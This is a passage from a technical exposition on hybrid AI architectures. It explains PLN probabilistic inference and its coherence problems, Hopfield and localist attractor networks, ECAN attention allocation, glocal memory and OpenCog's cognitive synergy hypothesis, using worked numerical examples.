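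The engine can get the rate for non-steel objects from the totals. Every rusty object is either steel or not, so:

s_C = s_B s_BC + (1 − s_B) × P(C|not B)

Rearranging gives P(C|not B) = (s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B). Putting everything back into the first equation gives the deduction rule:

s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (s_C − s_B s_BC)(1 − s_AB)/(1 − s_B)

For the scrapyard, the first part is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second is (0.3 − 0.18) × 0.2/0.8 = 0.03, so an estimated 75% of the bicycles are rusty.

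The same calculation is easy to follow as a count:

| | Rusty | Not rusty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not steel | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| All objects | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the yard has 100 bicycles, 80 are steel. At the usual rate for steel, 72 of those are rusty. The other 20 rust at the rate for non-steel objects, 120 in 800, which adds 3 more.

### When the assumption is false

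Now suppose the owners had painted their bicycles, which protects the steel. The yard contains only 20 steel objects without rust, and all 20 could be bicycles, which would leave 60 rusty steel bicycles. If the remaining 20 bicycles are aluminium, none of them rusts, so 60% of the bicycles are rusty. The rule still gives 75%, although all its premises are exactly right.

The error can be much larger. If the yard had only 25 bicycles, 20 of them steel, then all 20 could be the ones without rust and the true figure could be zero. The estimate would not change, because the rule doesn't use the number of bicycles.

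Goertzel and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which two premises of strength 0.5 fit a true answer of either 0 or 1. They defend the rule as an average, proving that it gives exactly the mean value of s_AC over all choices of A, B and C that match the given strengths, if each choice is equally likely. An unknown dependency such as the paint makes some of those choices much more likely than others, and they accept the resulting error as unavoidable. A known dependency is easier to handle. If the system had counted the 60 rusty steel bicycles, it could replace the 0.72 in the calculation with 0.60 and get 0.63.

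Real concepts also tend to break the independence assumption in a particular direction. Bicycles resemble each other more than randomly chosen objects do, so finding one rusty bicycle raises the chance that the next one is rusty. The designers reason that once the system knows two such concepts overlap, the rule will usually underestimate how much. They offer an alternative that treats each concept as a compact region, such as an arc of a circle, instead of a random scatter of objects. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, calls this alternative crude too, but considers the independence assumption arguably cruder.

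### Induction and abduction

Logicians use "induction" for generalising from cases and "abduction" for reasoning back to a likely explanation. PLN gives both words narrower meanings, and builds both rules from deduction and Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability round:

P(B|A) = P(A|B) × P(B) / P(A)

In induction, both premises are about the same group. Suppose 40% of the steel objects in the yard are bicycles and 90% are rusty. If 20% of all objects in the yard are steel and 10% are bicycles, Bayes' rule gives the share of bicycles that are steel as 0.4 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.8. The deduction rule then combines this result with the 90% figure to estimate the share of bicycles that are rusty.

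In abduction, the premises share a property. Suppose 80% of bicycles and 60% of rusty objects are steel. If 30% of all objects are rusty and 20% are steel, Bayes' rule gives the share of steel objects that are rusty as 0.6 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.9. Deduction again gives 0.75, the estimated share of bicycles that are rusty.

Deduction is infallible when its premises are certain, but induction and abduction can still be wrong. For example, given that all cats and all dogs are mammals, PLN's abduction rule estimates the chance that a cat is a dog as the share of mammals that are dogs. A real system would need other evidence to correct this estimate, and Goertzel and colleagues say that any complex inference in PLN combines many rules. They also expect the system to need a separate process for inventing hypotheses in scientific explanation.

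### PLN and its neighbours

Cyc usually prefers the more specific argument, whereas PLN's simple revision formula weighs arguments by the amount of evidence. For the aluminium bicycle, a large count for metal things in general could wrongly outweigh a small count for aluminium ones.

PLN partly addresses Lenat's complaint about invented numbers. Its designers want strengths to come from the system's own observations, and a guess can be given a low confidence. But people who write rules by hand still have to make up the numbers. In a virtual-pet project, Goertzel and colleagues chose each rule's strength from seven levels, five of which ran from "very low" to "very high". Most of the rules they print have the default strength, "high".

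Fuzzy logic also attaches numbers between 0 and 1 to statements, but they measure how far a statement is true, not how likely it is to be true. A fuzzy value of 0.6 for "Jim is tall" means that Jim is somewhat tall, and a full set of measurements would leave it at 0.6. If 0.6 were a probability, it would mean that Jim may or may not turn out to count as tall, and more information should move it towards 0 or 1. PLN includes a fuzzy relation for cases like a stepchild's membership of a family, and keeps it separate from the probabilistic relations.

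A Bayesian network is closer to PLN. In its standard form, it has a fixed set of variables and no loops, and its diagram shows all the independence assumptions in advance. This guarantees that its numbers fit together into a single probability distribution. PLN's designers gave up this guarantee to get a more expressive language, which has variables, quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") and statements about other statements. They also wanted to combine truth values from different sets of observations. They concede that the simplest part of PLN is not very different from "loopy" Bayesian methods, which allow circular connections.

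PLN is most closely related to Non-Axiomatic Logic, the logic of Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), and began as an attempt, in collaboration with Wang, to build a probabilistic version of it. Each statement in Wang's logic has a frequency, the share of the evidence so far that supports it, and a confidence, which is again n/(n + k). Wang designed the logic for a system that must learn from its own experience with limited resources. Its truth values summarise that experience and are deliberately not probabilities. The inference rules page of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's course at Temple University, describes revision as a form of average and says that the logic tolerates inconsistent knowledge.

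Wang's logic has no strengths for single terms, so it can't use Bayes' rule. Its induction rule copies the frequency of one premise, and the other premise affects only the confidence. In the version that PLN's designers discuss, deduction gives a frequency of f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂). For the scrapyard this is 0.73, whatever the proportions of steel and rust in the yard.

In 2024 Goertzel compared PLN with Wang's logic in cases where PLN has almost no information about how common its terms are. Multiplying strength by confidence gave 0.302 in both logics for an example of deduction. For induction the results were 0.302 and 0.301, and for abduction they were 0.084 in PLN and 0.118 in Wang's logic, a gap of about 40%. The match for deduction follows directly from the simplified formulas, so it isn't independent evidence that the logics agree. When PLN has information about how common its terms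 are, the two logics usually give very different answers.

### The coherence objection

Each PLN rule uses only a few statements at a time, so the probabilities in a large knowledge base may be incoherent, meaning that no single distribution over possible worlds could produce all of them. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013), for example, defines the probability of a sentence as the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

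The scrapyard example shows how PLN's probabilities can become incoherent. Suppose the engine estimates that 75% of the 100 bicycles are rusty because most are steel, and then that only 5% are rusty because most are painted and painted things seldom rust. If both estimates have the same count, revision averages them to 40%. But the knowledge base still implies that 80 of the bicycles are steel and that only 20 steel objects in the whole yard are free of rust, so at least 60 bicycles must be rusty and the stored numbers can't all be true.

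To stay coherent, a reasoner often has to answer with a range of probabilities. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes the limits that Nils Nilsson's 1986 probabilistic logic places on the probability of a conclusion. If "it is raining" has a probability of 0.7 and "if it is raining, the bicycle is wet" has a probability of 0.9, then the probability that the bicycle is wet is between 0.6 and 0.9. For the 100 bicycles in the yard, the strengths allow anything from 60% to 100% to be rusty, and PLN's 75% is one choice within that range.

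The objection is awkward for PLN's designers because they justify their use of probability with a theorem by Richard Cox. The theorem shows that any measure of plausibility that meets a few common-sense conditions must be a rescaled probability. A knowledge base whose numbers fit no probability distribution does not meet those conditions as a whole, even if each inference rule comes from probability theory.

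Goertzel and colleagues reply, partly on practical grounds, that the ranges from strict methods are generally far too wide to be useful. The amount of computation needed for exact probabilistic inference is a further problem. They also doubt that a single distribution covering everything a system knows is the right goal, or even exists. PLN's truth values can come from different samples and contexts, and even properly collected samples often conflict.

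They do accept that errors build up when a system reasons repeatedly from its own conclusions. To limit this, they propose searching for truth values that stay close to the original data and that PLN's rules would leave almost unchanged. They also suggest continuing to mix in new observations, which they expect to pull the network towards rough consistency. They tried repeated inference on 1,000 small networks, each with three relationships between random sets. The strengths averaged about 0.3, and the straight-line distance between the three final values and the three true ones was about 0.075. Larger networks gave similar results.

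This is encouraging, but random sets suit the independence assumption best, and the designers had tried the approach only in very simple experiments. Values that PLN's rules leave unchanged are also not necessarily coherent in the strict sense. Goertzel's *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) later derived PLN's simple truth values from a logic in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable. It still describes many of PLN's formulas as heuristic estimates for use when information is inadequate. So the objection is correct, and a strength in PLN is best read as an estimate from particular evidence. These small experiments don't show how much the incoherence matters in practice in a large knowledge base.

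### Uncertain but still explicit

The statement "Subset Bicycle SteelThing <0.8, 0.5>" is still explicit, because its numbers, like its terms, have stated meanings. The Hyperon project, OpenCog's current successor, describes PLN in *About PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks)* as a "symbolic reasoning system" that produces derivations. Uncertainty alone therefore can't explain why a hybrid system that uses PLN would be opaque.

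A reader can check the scrapyard inference by hand, because the conclusion of 0.75 came from four stored strengths and one formula. Anyone who knows about the paint can point to the assumption that failed. If a new survey lowers the estimated share of steel bicycles from 0.8 to 0.6, the same formula gives 0.60 for rust.

PLN's records have gaps. Goertzel and colleagues suggest limiting a trail to 10 or 20 entries to save memory, so a much-revised statement may have lost part of its history. Some terms come from perception and have names like Pixel_444 and Contour_7565, which a reader may find no more informative than G1073. That problem would remain even if every statement in the system were certain.

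## Attractor networks: memory as stable patterns of activity

PLN stores its knowledge as statements that a reader can examine one at a time. Hybrid systems may also store memories as attractors, which are harder to examine separately. An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a dynamical system moves from nearby starting points. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is the bottom. In an attractor network, the state is the activity of all the units together, and each stable pattern of activity can serve as a memory. Given part of a pattern, the network fills in the rest.

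The standard example is the Hopfield network, for which John Hopfield shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) showed that many simple, equivalent units could together act as a content-addressable memory, which retrieves a whole stored item from part of it.

### A memory in four units

Each unit in a Hopfield network has the value +1 or −1, and a weight joins every pair. To store a pattern p, the designer multiplies the values of each two units:

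w_ij = p_i × p_j

The connection between two units gets a weight of +1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they disagree. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that brain cells strengthen their connection when they are active together.

Suppose the pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 have the same value, and so do units 3 and 4, so the connections within those two pairs get a weight of +1. The other four pairs get −1. No unit connects to itself.

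To recall the pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. The unit multiplies each other unit's value by the connecting weight and adds up the results:

h_i = Σ w_ij s_j

Here s_j is the current value of unit j. The unit being updated becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero.

If the network starts from (1, −1, −1, −1), only the second unit is wrong. Its sum is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3, so it flips to +1, which completes the pattern. The sums for the other three units are 1, −1 and −1, which match their current values, so they don't change even if they are updated first.

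Hopfield's way of proving that such a network settles was to define an energy, which measures how badly the current state fits the weights:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The sum counts every pair twice, so it has a ½ in front. Each pair contributes −1 to the energy if it fits its weight and +1 if it doesn't. At the start of the example, three pairs fit and three don't, so the energy is 0. After the flip, all six fit, and the energy is −6.

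The network has only 16 possible states, so a short table can show the whole energy landscape.

| Units that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −6 |

The last row is the reverse of the stored pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1). Nobody stored it, but it is just as stable, because reversing every unit doesn't change which pairs of units agree.

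### Why the energy never rises

When unit i updates, only the energy terms that include it can change, and these add up to −s_i h_i. The update gives s_i the same sign as h_i, which makes −s_i h_i as low as possible. A flip therefore lowers the energy by twice the size of h_i, which in the example was 2 × 3 = 6. A unit doesn't flip if h_i is zero, so every flip lowers the energy, and the network can't return to a state it has left. Because the number of states is finite, the network must eventually stop changing.

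The argument holds only if the units update one at a time. If two units joined by a weight of +1 start at (1, −1) and update together, each copies the other's old value, so they swap values forever. The weights must also be symmetric, meaning that unit 1 affects unit 2 exactly as unit 2 affects unit 1. If unit 1 copies unit 2 but unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1, the pair cycles through all four of its states forever.

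An endless cycle can be an attractor. Goertzel (2008), in *Document on Hopfield network*, a message to OpenCog's developers, noted that storing periodic or chaotic attractors requires asymmetric weights, and that few people had used these attractors as practical memories because they are more complex. A little asymmetry need not stop a network from storing ordinary memories, however. Rolls (2010), in *Attractor networks*, a review of such networks in the brain, points out that the energy analysis strictly applies only to fully connected, symmetric networks, but that networks with many missing connections and asymmetric remaining ones have the same general properties.

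### Several memories in the same weights

A patient reader could work out a single stored pattern from the weights, but adding a second pattern makes this harder. To store (1, −1, 1, −1) as well, the designer calculates its six products and adds them to the existing weights. Four of the six weights cancel to zero. The other two, between units 1 and 4 and between units 2 and 3, become −2.

These two weights now hold both memories. They favour any state in which unit 1 differs from unit 4 and unit 2 differs from unit 3. Four states meet this condition, the two stored patterns and their reverses, and the weights contain no record of which ones the designer stored. No single connection holds either memory, so an engineer can't remove one memory by cutting a connection. Setting the weight between units 2 and 3 to zero damages both memories equally. The engineer could remove one memory by subtracting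 its pattern's six products from the weights, but only if they already knew the pattern.

The cue (1, −1, −1, −1) also used to lead to a single state, but it is now one error away from each stored pattern. The network recalls the first pattern if unit 2 updates before unit 3, and the second if unit 3 updates first.

In a larger network with dozens of patterns, every weight is a sum of contributions from all of them, which is what people mean when they say that a distributed memory has no single location. Rolls notes that attractor networks also tolerate damage, as subsymbolic systems usually do. In the network with one pattern, if the connection between units 1 and 2 is removed, unit 2 still receives a sum of 2, so it recovers its correct value.

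### Capacity and false memories

A classical Hopfield network can hold about 0.138 random patterns per unit, or about 14 patterns in 100 units. The limit comes from interference between patterns. Suppose a network of 1,000 units stores 138 patterns, and its current state is one of them. That pattern's contribution to the weights pushes each unit toward its correct value with a strength of 999. The other 137 patterns push in random directions. These pushes mostly cancel but leave noise with a standard deviation of about 370. In three or four units out of 1,000, the noise will be large enough to cause a wrong flip.

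The network can tolerate a few wrong units. But each one adds a little noise for the rest, and above the storage limit the errors multiply until the network ends up far from any stored pattern. So although such a network withstands damage well, overloading it can make nearly all its memories fail suddenly and at once.

The limit assumes that about half the units are on in each pattern. Sparse patterns, in which few units are active, interfere with each other much less. Rolls estimates that a network with 12,000 connections per neuron, the figure for one region of the rat hippocampus, could store about 36,000 patterns if each used 2% of the neurons. Each sparse pattern carries less information than a dense one, but the gain is still large.

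The network can also settle into a spurious attractor, a stable state that nobody stored, like the reversed pattern in the example. Other spurious attractors blend several stored patterns. If each unit takes the majority value from three stored patterns, the result is usually stable in a lightly loaded network, though it matches each of the three on only about 75% of the units. Heavily loaded networks also have stable states that resemble no stored pattern. A network settles into these states just as it settles into a stored pattern, so settling alone doesn't show that it has retrieved a memory.

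### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

The energy of a Hopfield network depends on the overlap between its current state and each stored pattern. The overlap is the sum of the products p_i s_i, which is 4 for a perfect match in the four-unit network and 0 when half the units are wrong. Apart from a constant, the classical energy is −½ times the sum of the squared overlaps. Squaring doesn't favour the best match strongly enough, so many poor matches can together outweigh a good one.

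In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square of the overlap with steeper functions. An overlap of 100 counts 25 times as much as an overlap of 20 when both are squared, but 625 times as much when both are raised to the fourth power. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) calls the resulting models dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks. In IBM Research's interview *In search of AI algorithms that mimic the brain*, Krotov recalls that a year later Mete Demircigil and colleagues found a version whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units.

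A group led by Sepp Hochreiter then connected these networks to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. Transformers use an operation called attention to update the representation of each word with information from other parts of the text. For each word, attention compares one list of numbers, the query, with another list, the key, for every word in view. A step called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which are then used to average a third set of lists, the values. Recall in a modern Hopfield network with an exponential function can follow nearly the same steps, with the current state as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

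Suppose the network stores the same two patterns as before, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, −1, 1). The overlaps are 2 and −2. With the simplest setting, softmax gives the first pattern a weight of e²/(e² + e⁻²), or about 0.98, and the second about 0.02. Their weighted average is roughly (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1), so one step almost completes the first pattern.

The correspondence between the two formulas is precise, but the "memories" that attention retrieves in this way come from the text the model is currently processing. The correspondence doesn't show that the model stores what it learned in training as attractors, or that one step of attention settles into a stable state.

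### One unit for each memory

Designers can avoid sharing weights between memories altogether. *A generative model for attractor dynamics* (Zemel and Mozer, 1999) proposed localist attractor networks, in which every attractor has its own unit. Zemel and Mozer traced most problems with ordinary attractor networks, including spurious attractors and computationally demanding training, to the way each connection helps encode several memories.

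Their network has state units, which hold the current pattern, and attractor units, which each store a full pattern and a number for the strength of its pull. At each step, the state moves towards a weighted average of the stored patterns, and a pattern gets more weight the stronger its pull and the closer it is to the current state. As the state approaches one pattern, that pattern's weight grows until the state settles on it. If all the patterns have the same length and strength, the weights follow the same softmax formula as in the modern Hopfield network, which researchers reached from a different starting point almost two decades later.

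Wiring such a network is trivial when the designer knows the patterns, and so is finding out what it has stored, since each memory is stored in one place. In one set of simulations, Zemel and Mozer placed 200 attractors at random in a network with 200 state units. False resting places were extremely rare unless they distorted more than 85% of the input's features. A classical Hopfield network with 200 units would hold only about 28 random patterns. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Hopfield network, because the localist network's 200 patterns of 200 values each take 40,000 stored numbers, about twice as many as the Hopfield network has weights.

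The number of attractor units a localist network needs grows quickly when memories are combinations of parts. With ten hats, ten coats and ten pairs of shoes, it needs 1,000 units to cover every outfit. Zemel and Mozer accept that their approach is inefficient in such cases, and recommend it when there are few memories.

A network's answers can need explanation even when every unit has a label. Zemel and Mozer built a network with an attractor for each of 423 three-letter English words and gave it the non-word DEG. PEG, BEG, DEN and DOG are all one letter away. The network settled on BEG because nearby attractors reinforce each other's pull, which Zemel and Mozer call a gang effect, and the various groups of words that share two letters happened to favour B, E and G. No single unit accounts for the result, but a reader can reconstruct it from units that each have a clear meaning.

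### Importance as a currency

OpenCog's attractor memory began as a way to divide up computing time. An AI system with a large store of knowledge can't process all of it at once, so it needs a way to determine which items matter now. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) describes a mechanism, ECAN, that selects those items and can also act as an associative memory.

ECAN attaches two numbers to each atom (a node or link in OpenCog's knowledge store). Short-term importance indicates how urgently the atom needs processing. Long-term importance indicates how valuable it is to keep in memory, and a separate process can delete atoms whose long-term importance is low. The atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the attentional focus. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes the focus as a "moving bubble of attention".

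The designers treat both kinds of importance as artificial currencies. When an atom is useful to another process, such as PLN inference, a central bank pays that atom a wage. Atoms with high importance pay rent to the bank, so an atom that stops being useful gradually drops out of the focus. The total amount of each currency normally stays the same.

Atoms also pass importance to each other along Hebbian links. The number on a link from A to B is the probability that B is in the attentional focus if A is, and the link strengthens when both atoms are important at the same time. Inverse links connect atoms that tend not to be in the focus together.

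As a simplified example, suppose Bicycle has 100 units of short-term importance, while Wheel and Rust have none. Bicycle's links to Wheel and Rust have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, but the designer lets an atom pass on at most half of its importance in one cycle. To stay within this limit, the program scales the links down to 0.3 and 0.2. Bicycle then gives 30 units to Wheel and 20 to Rust, and keeps 50. If this lifts Wheel over the threshold into the focus, thinking about bicycles has brought wheels to mind.

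Goertzel's *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes spreading importance in this way as a crude substitute that takes little computation. A program could in principle calculate an optimal path for attention, but the paper calls this "insanely expensive".

ECAN resembles a Hopfield network fairly closely. Atoms correspond to units, Hebbian links to weights, and being in the focus to being switched on. Atoms that the system has often used together can become an attractor, so that stimulating a few of them brings in the rest. The main difference is that a Hopfield network has no fixed total of activity. In ECAN, an atom can gain importance only if other atoms or the bank lose it, so memories have to compete for space in the focus.

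### Testing ECAN as a memory

Ikle and colleagues tested ECAN within OpenCog much as researchers test a Hopfield network. They imprinted binary patterns by stimulating the atoms that were "on" in each one, then supplied noisy versions as cues and checked whether the network recovered the originals. They tried both the conventional Hebbian rule and a variant by Amos Storkey designed to increase capacity.

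Their main finding was that ECAN could store about as many patterns as a Hopfield network with the same numbers of nodes and links, but only if each memory fitted inside the attentional focus. They gave no capacity figures or error rates and left a full discussion to a later publication. They noted that a memory in typical Hopfield experiments covers about 20% to 50% of the units. They expected OpenCog's memories to be one or two orders of magnitude smaller, which would make the size of the focus less of a limitation.

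They also offered a proof that, with suitable settings, ECAN converges to a stable state, but it doesn't show that a cue will lead to the right memory. The proof treats each atom's importance separately and leaves out the exchange of importance between atoms. It also relies on a theorem about functions with exactly one resting point, whereas a useful memory needs a different one for each pattern.

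A second version of ECAN has a quantity closer to Hopfield's energy. For each atom, the program calculates the difference between the importance the atom receives and the importance it gives out in a cycle. Taxes and welfare payments then push the average difference down towards zero, where no atom gains or loses importance. The designers add that this isn't always desirable. A system whose attention has settled has also stopped moving on to new topics.

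### Glocal memory

A hybrid system can store a memory both in a single unit and as a pattern spread over many. Goertzel calls such a memory "glocal", from "global" and "local", and activating either form tends to activate the other. His example, in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". Researchers had found single cells in the human hippocampus that fired in response to the actress's face, voice or name. Goertzel suggests that these cells interact with attractors spread across the cortex. The local form is easier to combine with other concepts in reasoning, while the distributed form is easier to reshape or to retrieve from a fragment.

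In OpenCog, the local form of "cat" is a node with that label. The distributed form is a map, a set of atoms that regularly become active together and jointly represent something that no single atom does. Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) calls the creation of a new node from a map "map encapsulation". PLN can then reason about the concept as it would about any other term. The reverse step happens implicitly, as inference and the spread of importance activate the atoms associated with the node.

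Goertzel's essay describes OpenCog's representations as already glocal, combining local and global forms, but the 2017 paper says that most of the work so far had focused on the local form, so the evidence came mostly from that form.

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller describe a small experiment on the combination in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*. Their ECAN network stored pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, with one node per pixel and 30% of the possible links. They added "key nodes" as local handles for the patterns. To test a picture, they changed each pixel in turn and checked whether the network could restore the original from every altered copy, within a set tolerance. They started with the newest picture and worked backwards until one failed.

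| Key nodes | Average number of pictures recalled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6 |
| 1 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 26.0 |

Adding ten key nodes improved recall by about 15%, although some of that gain may come from having 10% more nodes in the network. The test was also easy, since a cue with one wrong pixel is already 99% correct, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the classical limit of about 14 patterns for 100 units. The result is consistent with the theory of glocal memory but doesn't test its more interesting claim, that global and local memory together help a system think.

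A person inspecting the system learns less from a glocal key node than from an attractor unit in Zemel and Mozer's network. The attractor unit contains the complete pattern, so deleting it deletes the memory. The key node is a second record of a memory that also exists as a map. If an engineer deletes the node for "cat", the map may still influence what the system attends to, and later encapsulation could recreate the node. The map can also change as its links change, and the node then summarizes an earlier version of the pattern.

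The atoms in a map may each have a readable name, unlike the units of most neural networks. Someone who sees Bicycle, Raining, Monday and Late become active together can list the members, but still has to guess whether the map represents a bad commute, a particular day last March, or something that has no word in English. Encapsulating the map in a single node doesn't remove the guesswork, because a node that the program creates for itself has only a generated label such as G1073.

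## OpenCog and its successors: joining logic to subsymbolic parts

OpenCog connects PLN reasoning to attractor-based memory through the Atomspace, a shared graph that holds statements, procedures and the numbers attached to them. OpenCog grew out of the Novamente Cognition Engine, whose developers released large parts of it as open source in 2008. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the complete mind that the project was working towards, of which OpenCog implemented only a part.

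The Atomspace is a graph whose links can join any number of nodes, instead of the usual two, and can also point to other links. It can therefore hold "Casey believes that Lara had coffee" as a link from Casey to the link about Lara, much as CycL puts one statement inside another. OpenCog's processes read from this graph and write to it, so the attention mechanism can use a conclusion as soon as PLN reaches it.

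### One task, from start to finish

In 2012 the OpenCog team was working on agents for a game world similar to Minecraft. In one task, the agent watches another character build steps to reach a high object, then has to work out that steps might help in a different situation. Goertzel describes this as work in progress and reports no results, so the example below illustrates the design with invented numbers. Suppose the agent wants an apple on a high ledge.

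In the first step, perception, the game software (or a vision network, if the agent has a camera) adds atoms stating that the apple is on the ledge, that the ledge is out of reach and that there are blocks nearby. These statements are readable, but when they come from a vision network, its weights determine which ones are added. If the network mistakes a ball for an apple, the Atomspace will list an apple, and PLN will reason as if the ball were one.

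Attention then spreads from the goal and the apple along the Hebbian links. Suppose the link to the memory of the other character's steps is strong and the link to the memory of a ladder is weak. Only the memory of the steps then enters the attentional focus. Both memories may have readable names, but the numerical strengths of the links determine which one is selected.

PLN mostly draws its premises from the attentional focus. If the agent has seen four attempts to reach something by building steps, and three succeeded, the statement that steps make a high object reachable has a strength of 0.75. With k = 10, its confidence is 4/(4 + 10), or about 0.29. PLN applies the statement to the apple and concludes that steps would probably work. This inference is made by logic and a reader can check it, although its premises were selected by the attention mechanism.

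The agent still needs a procedure. MOSES, the part of OpenCog that learns programs, starts from a simple seed program such as "put a block by the wall". It tries variations, scores them and builds on the best, in a process modelled on evolution. It might arrive at a program that stacks blocks until the stack is high enough and then climbs it. A reader can follow the finished program line by line. But MOSES found it through a partly random search that selects programs by score, so no chain of reasons explains why it has this form rather than another that works equally well.

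Finally, the agent acts. If it gets the apple, it has seen four successes in five attempts, so the strength of the statement about steps rises to 0.8 and its confidence to 0.33. The atoms that helped also gain importance, and the links between them strengthen, which makes steps more likely to enter the focus next time. The system's statements about steps record the change in what it believes about them, but not the change in how likely it is to consider them.

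### Cognitive synergy

Now suppose there are no blocks. MOSES could keep varying its step-building program indefinitely, and every version would fail. PLN might help by inferring that a ladder or a tall companion would serve the same purpose. Goertzel calls this kind of mutual help cognitive synergy, and in 2012 he believed it was the main ingredient missing from AI.

The argument for synergy is that it reduces the computation needed for search. If a plan has 12 steps with 10 options at each, there are a trillion possible plans. A hint from another process that settles six of the steps leaves a million. Goertzel hypothesizes that each kind of knowledge has its own combinatorial explosion, and that a mind with limited computing power can achieve general intelligence only if its processes narrow each other's searches. To do this, they must be able to share unfinished work as well as final answers.

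*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* tries to define cognitive synergy precisely. A process is stuck when it can't find any step that is likely, with high confidence, to bring the system significantly closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. The paper measures synergy with an index based on how often such situations occur.

The index measures only whether two processes get stuck at different times. This is necessary for them to help each other, but it doesn't show that they do. A process that is always stuck would score very well alongside one that never is, although the system could discard the stuck process and lose nothing.

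The paper's conjectures come closer to the original idea. One is that processes with a lot of synergy will be similar enough to translate each other's partial results cheaply, but not so similar that they get stuck on the same problems. Another is that a detour through a second process will often be cheaper than carrying on with the first:

cost of continuing in A > cost of translating to B + cost of working in B + cost of translating back

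In the paper's example, a system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to conclude that Bob is helpful. Suppose logical inference would take 100 units of computation. If translating the problem for evolutionary learning takes 10 units, solving it takes 40 and translating the answer back takes 10, using evolutionary learning saves 40 units.

None of this proves that synergy exists in OpenCog or that general intelligence requires it. The paper contains three conjectures and no theorems, and it describes its own arguments about OpenCog as "hand-wavy". It also assumes that each process chooses its next step by looking for patterns in the system's own history, which OpenCog's processes did not yet do systematically.

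Confirming the claim would take an experiment in which researchers switch the parts on and off. Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a 2026 essay, proposes comparisons of this kind for every combination of the parts under study. With two parts, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Parts switched on | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| PLN | 30 |
| MOSES | 25 |
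| Both | 60 |

PLN alone adds 10 tasks and MOSES alone adds 5. If each solved only the tasks it can solve alone, the two together would solve at most 35. The other 25 tasks would be good evidence of synergy, provided that every version had the same computing budget. A further version, in which both parts run but can't access each other's unfinished work, would show whether sharing that work made the difference.

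A defender of synergy could answer a negative result by saying that the benefit appears only when every part is in place. Goertzel considers the possibility that 20 mechanisms together might achieve something that no 19 of them could. Nobody could test all of the more than one million combinations of 20 parts. But he also expects any worthwhile part to improve at least some measures as soon as it is added, and an experiment could refute that prediction.

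The essay acknowledges that the team had no suitable set of tests yet and that the mechanisms might not work together. Synergy was therefore still a hypothesis 14 years after the 2012 overview.

### Loose and tight coupling

In a loosely coupled system, each part finishes its work and then hands over the result, as the recogniser does in Mao's program for answering questions about coloured objects. The parts of a tightly coupled system change each other while they are running.

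Goertzel compares the two approaches in a plan to connect OpenCog to DeSTIN, a deep learning system for perception that represents patterns in space and time hierarchically. The "black box" version puts DeSTIN between OpenCog and a robot as a self-contained unit. The "white box" version adds links between the nodes inside DeSTIN and the atoms in OpenCog. For example, DeSTIN might rate a grey shape as equally likely to be a block or a shadow. If the Atomspace contains the belief that somebody has just put a block there, the links could make "block" the more likely reading before DeSTIN classifies the shape.

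Goertzel suspected that a black box would be enough for a reasonably capable robot but that robust intelligence would need a white box. This was a judgment about designs, as nobody had compared the two. Tight coupling has a risk that he doesn't discuss there. A false belief could make the system see a block that isn't there, and the sighting would then count as evidence for the belief. PLN's trails are supposed to catch this kind of circular reasoning, but they would miss it unless the system also recorded how its beliefs influenced perception.

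In 2009, Goertzel and Deborah Duong described OpenCog NS, a design with even tighter coupling. It paired OpenCog with a hierarchical attractor network, and each was to intervene in the other's internal operations so often that the two would behave as a single dynamical system. OpenCog would store local memories, and the network would store distributed ones.

A simple handover may not be enough for movement either. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenCog Hyperon* that a neural network controlling a robot's arm should receive the whole symbolic plan, not one action at a time. A robot needs to grip a cup differently to drink from it than to turn it upside down in a dishwasher. A network that receives only the instruction "pick up the cup" has no basis for choosing between the two grips.

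Older architectures also mix rules with numbers. When the rules in Soar can't settle on a next step, the program treats the obstacle as a new problem and stores the solution as a new rule. Soar gets unstuck much as OpenCog does, except that it usually relies on more reasoning of the same kind. ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thought, stores facts as symbols and retrieves them according to how recently and how often it has used them. CLARION is the closest to OpenCog's kind of hybrid, since it pairs explicit rules with neural networks and can extract rules from what the networks have learned.

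### What OpenCog achieved

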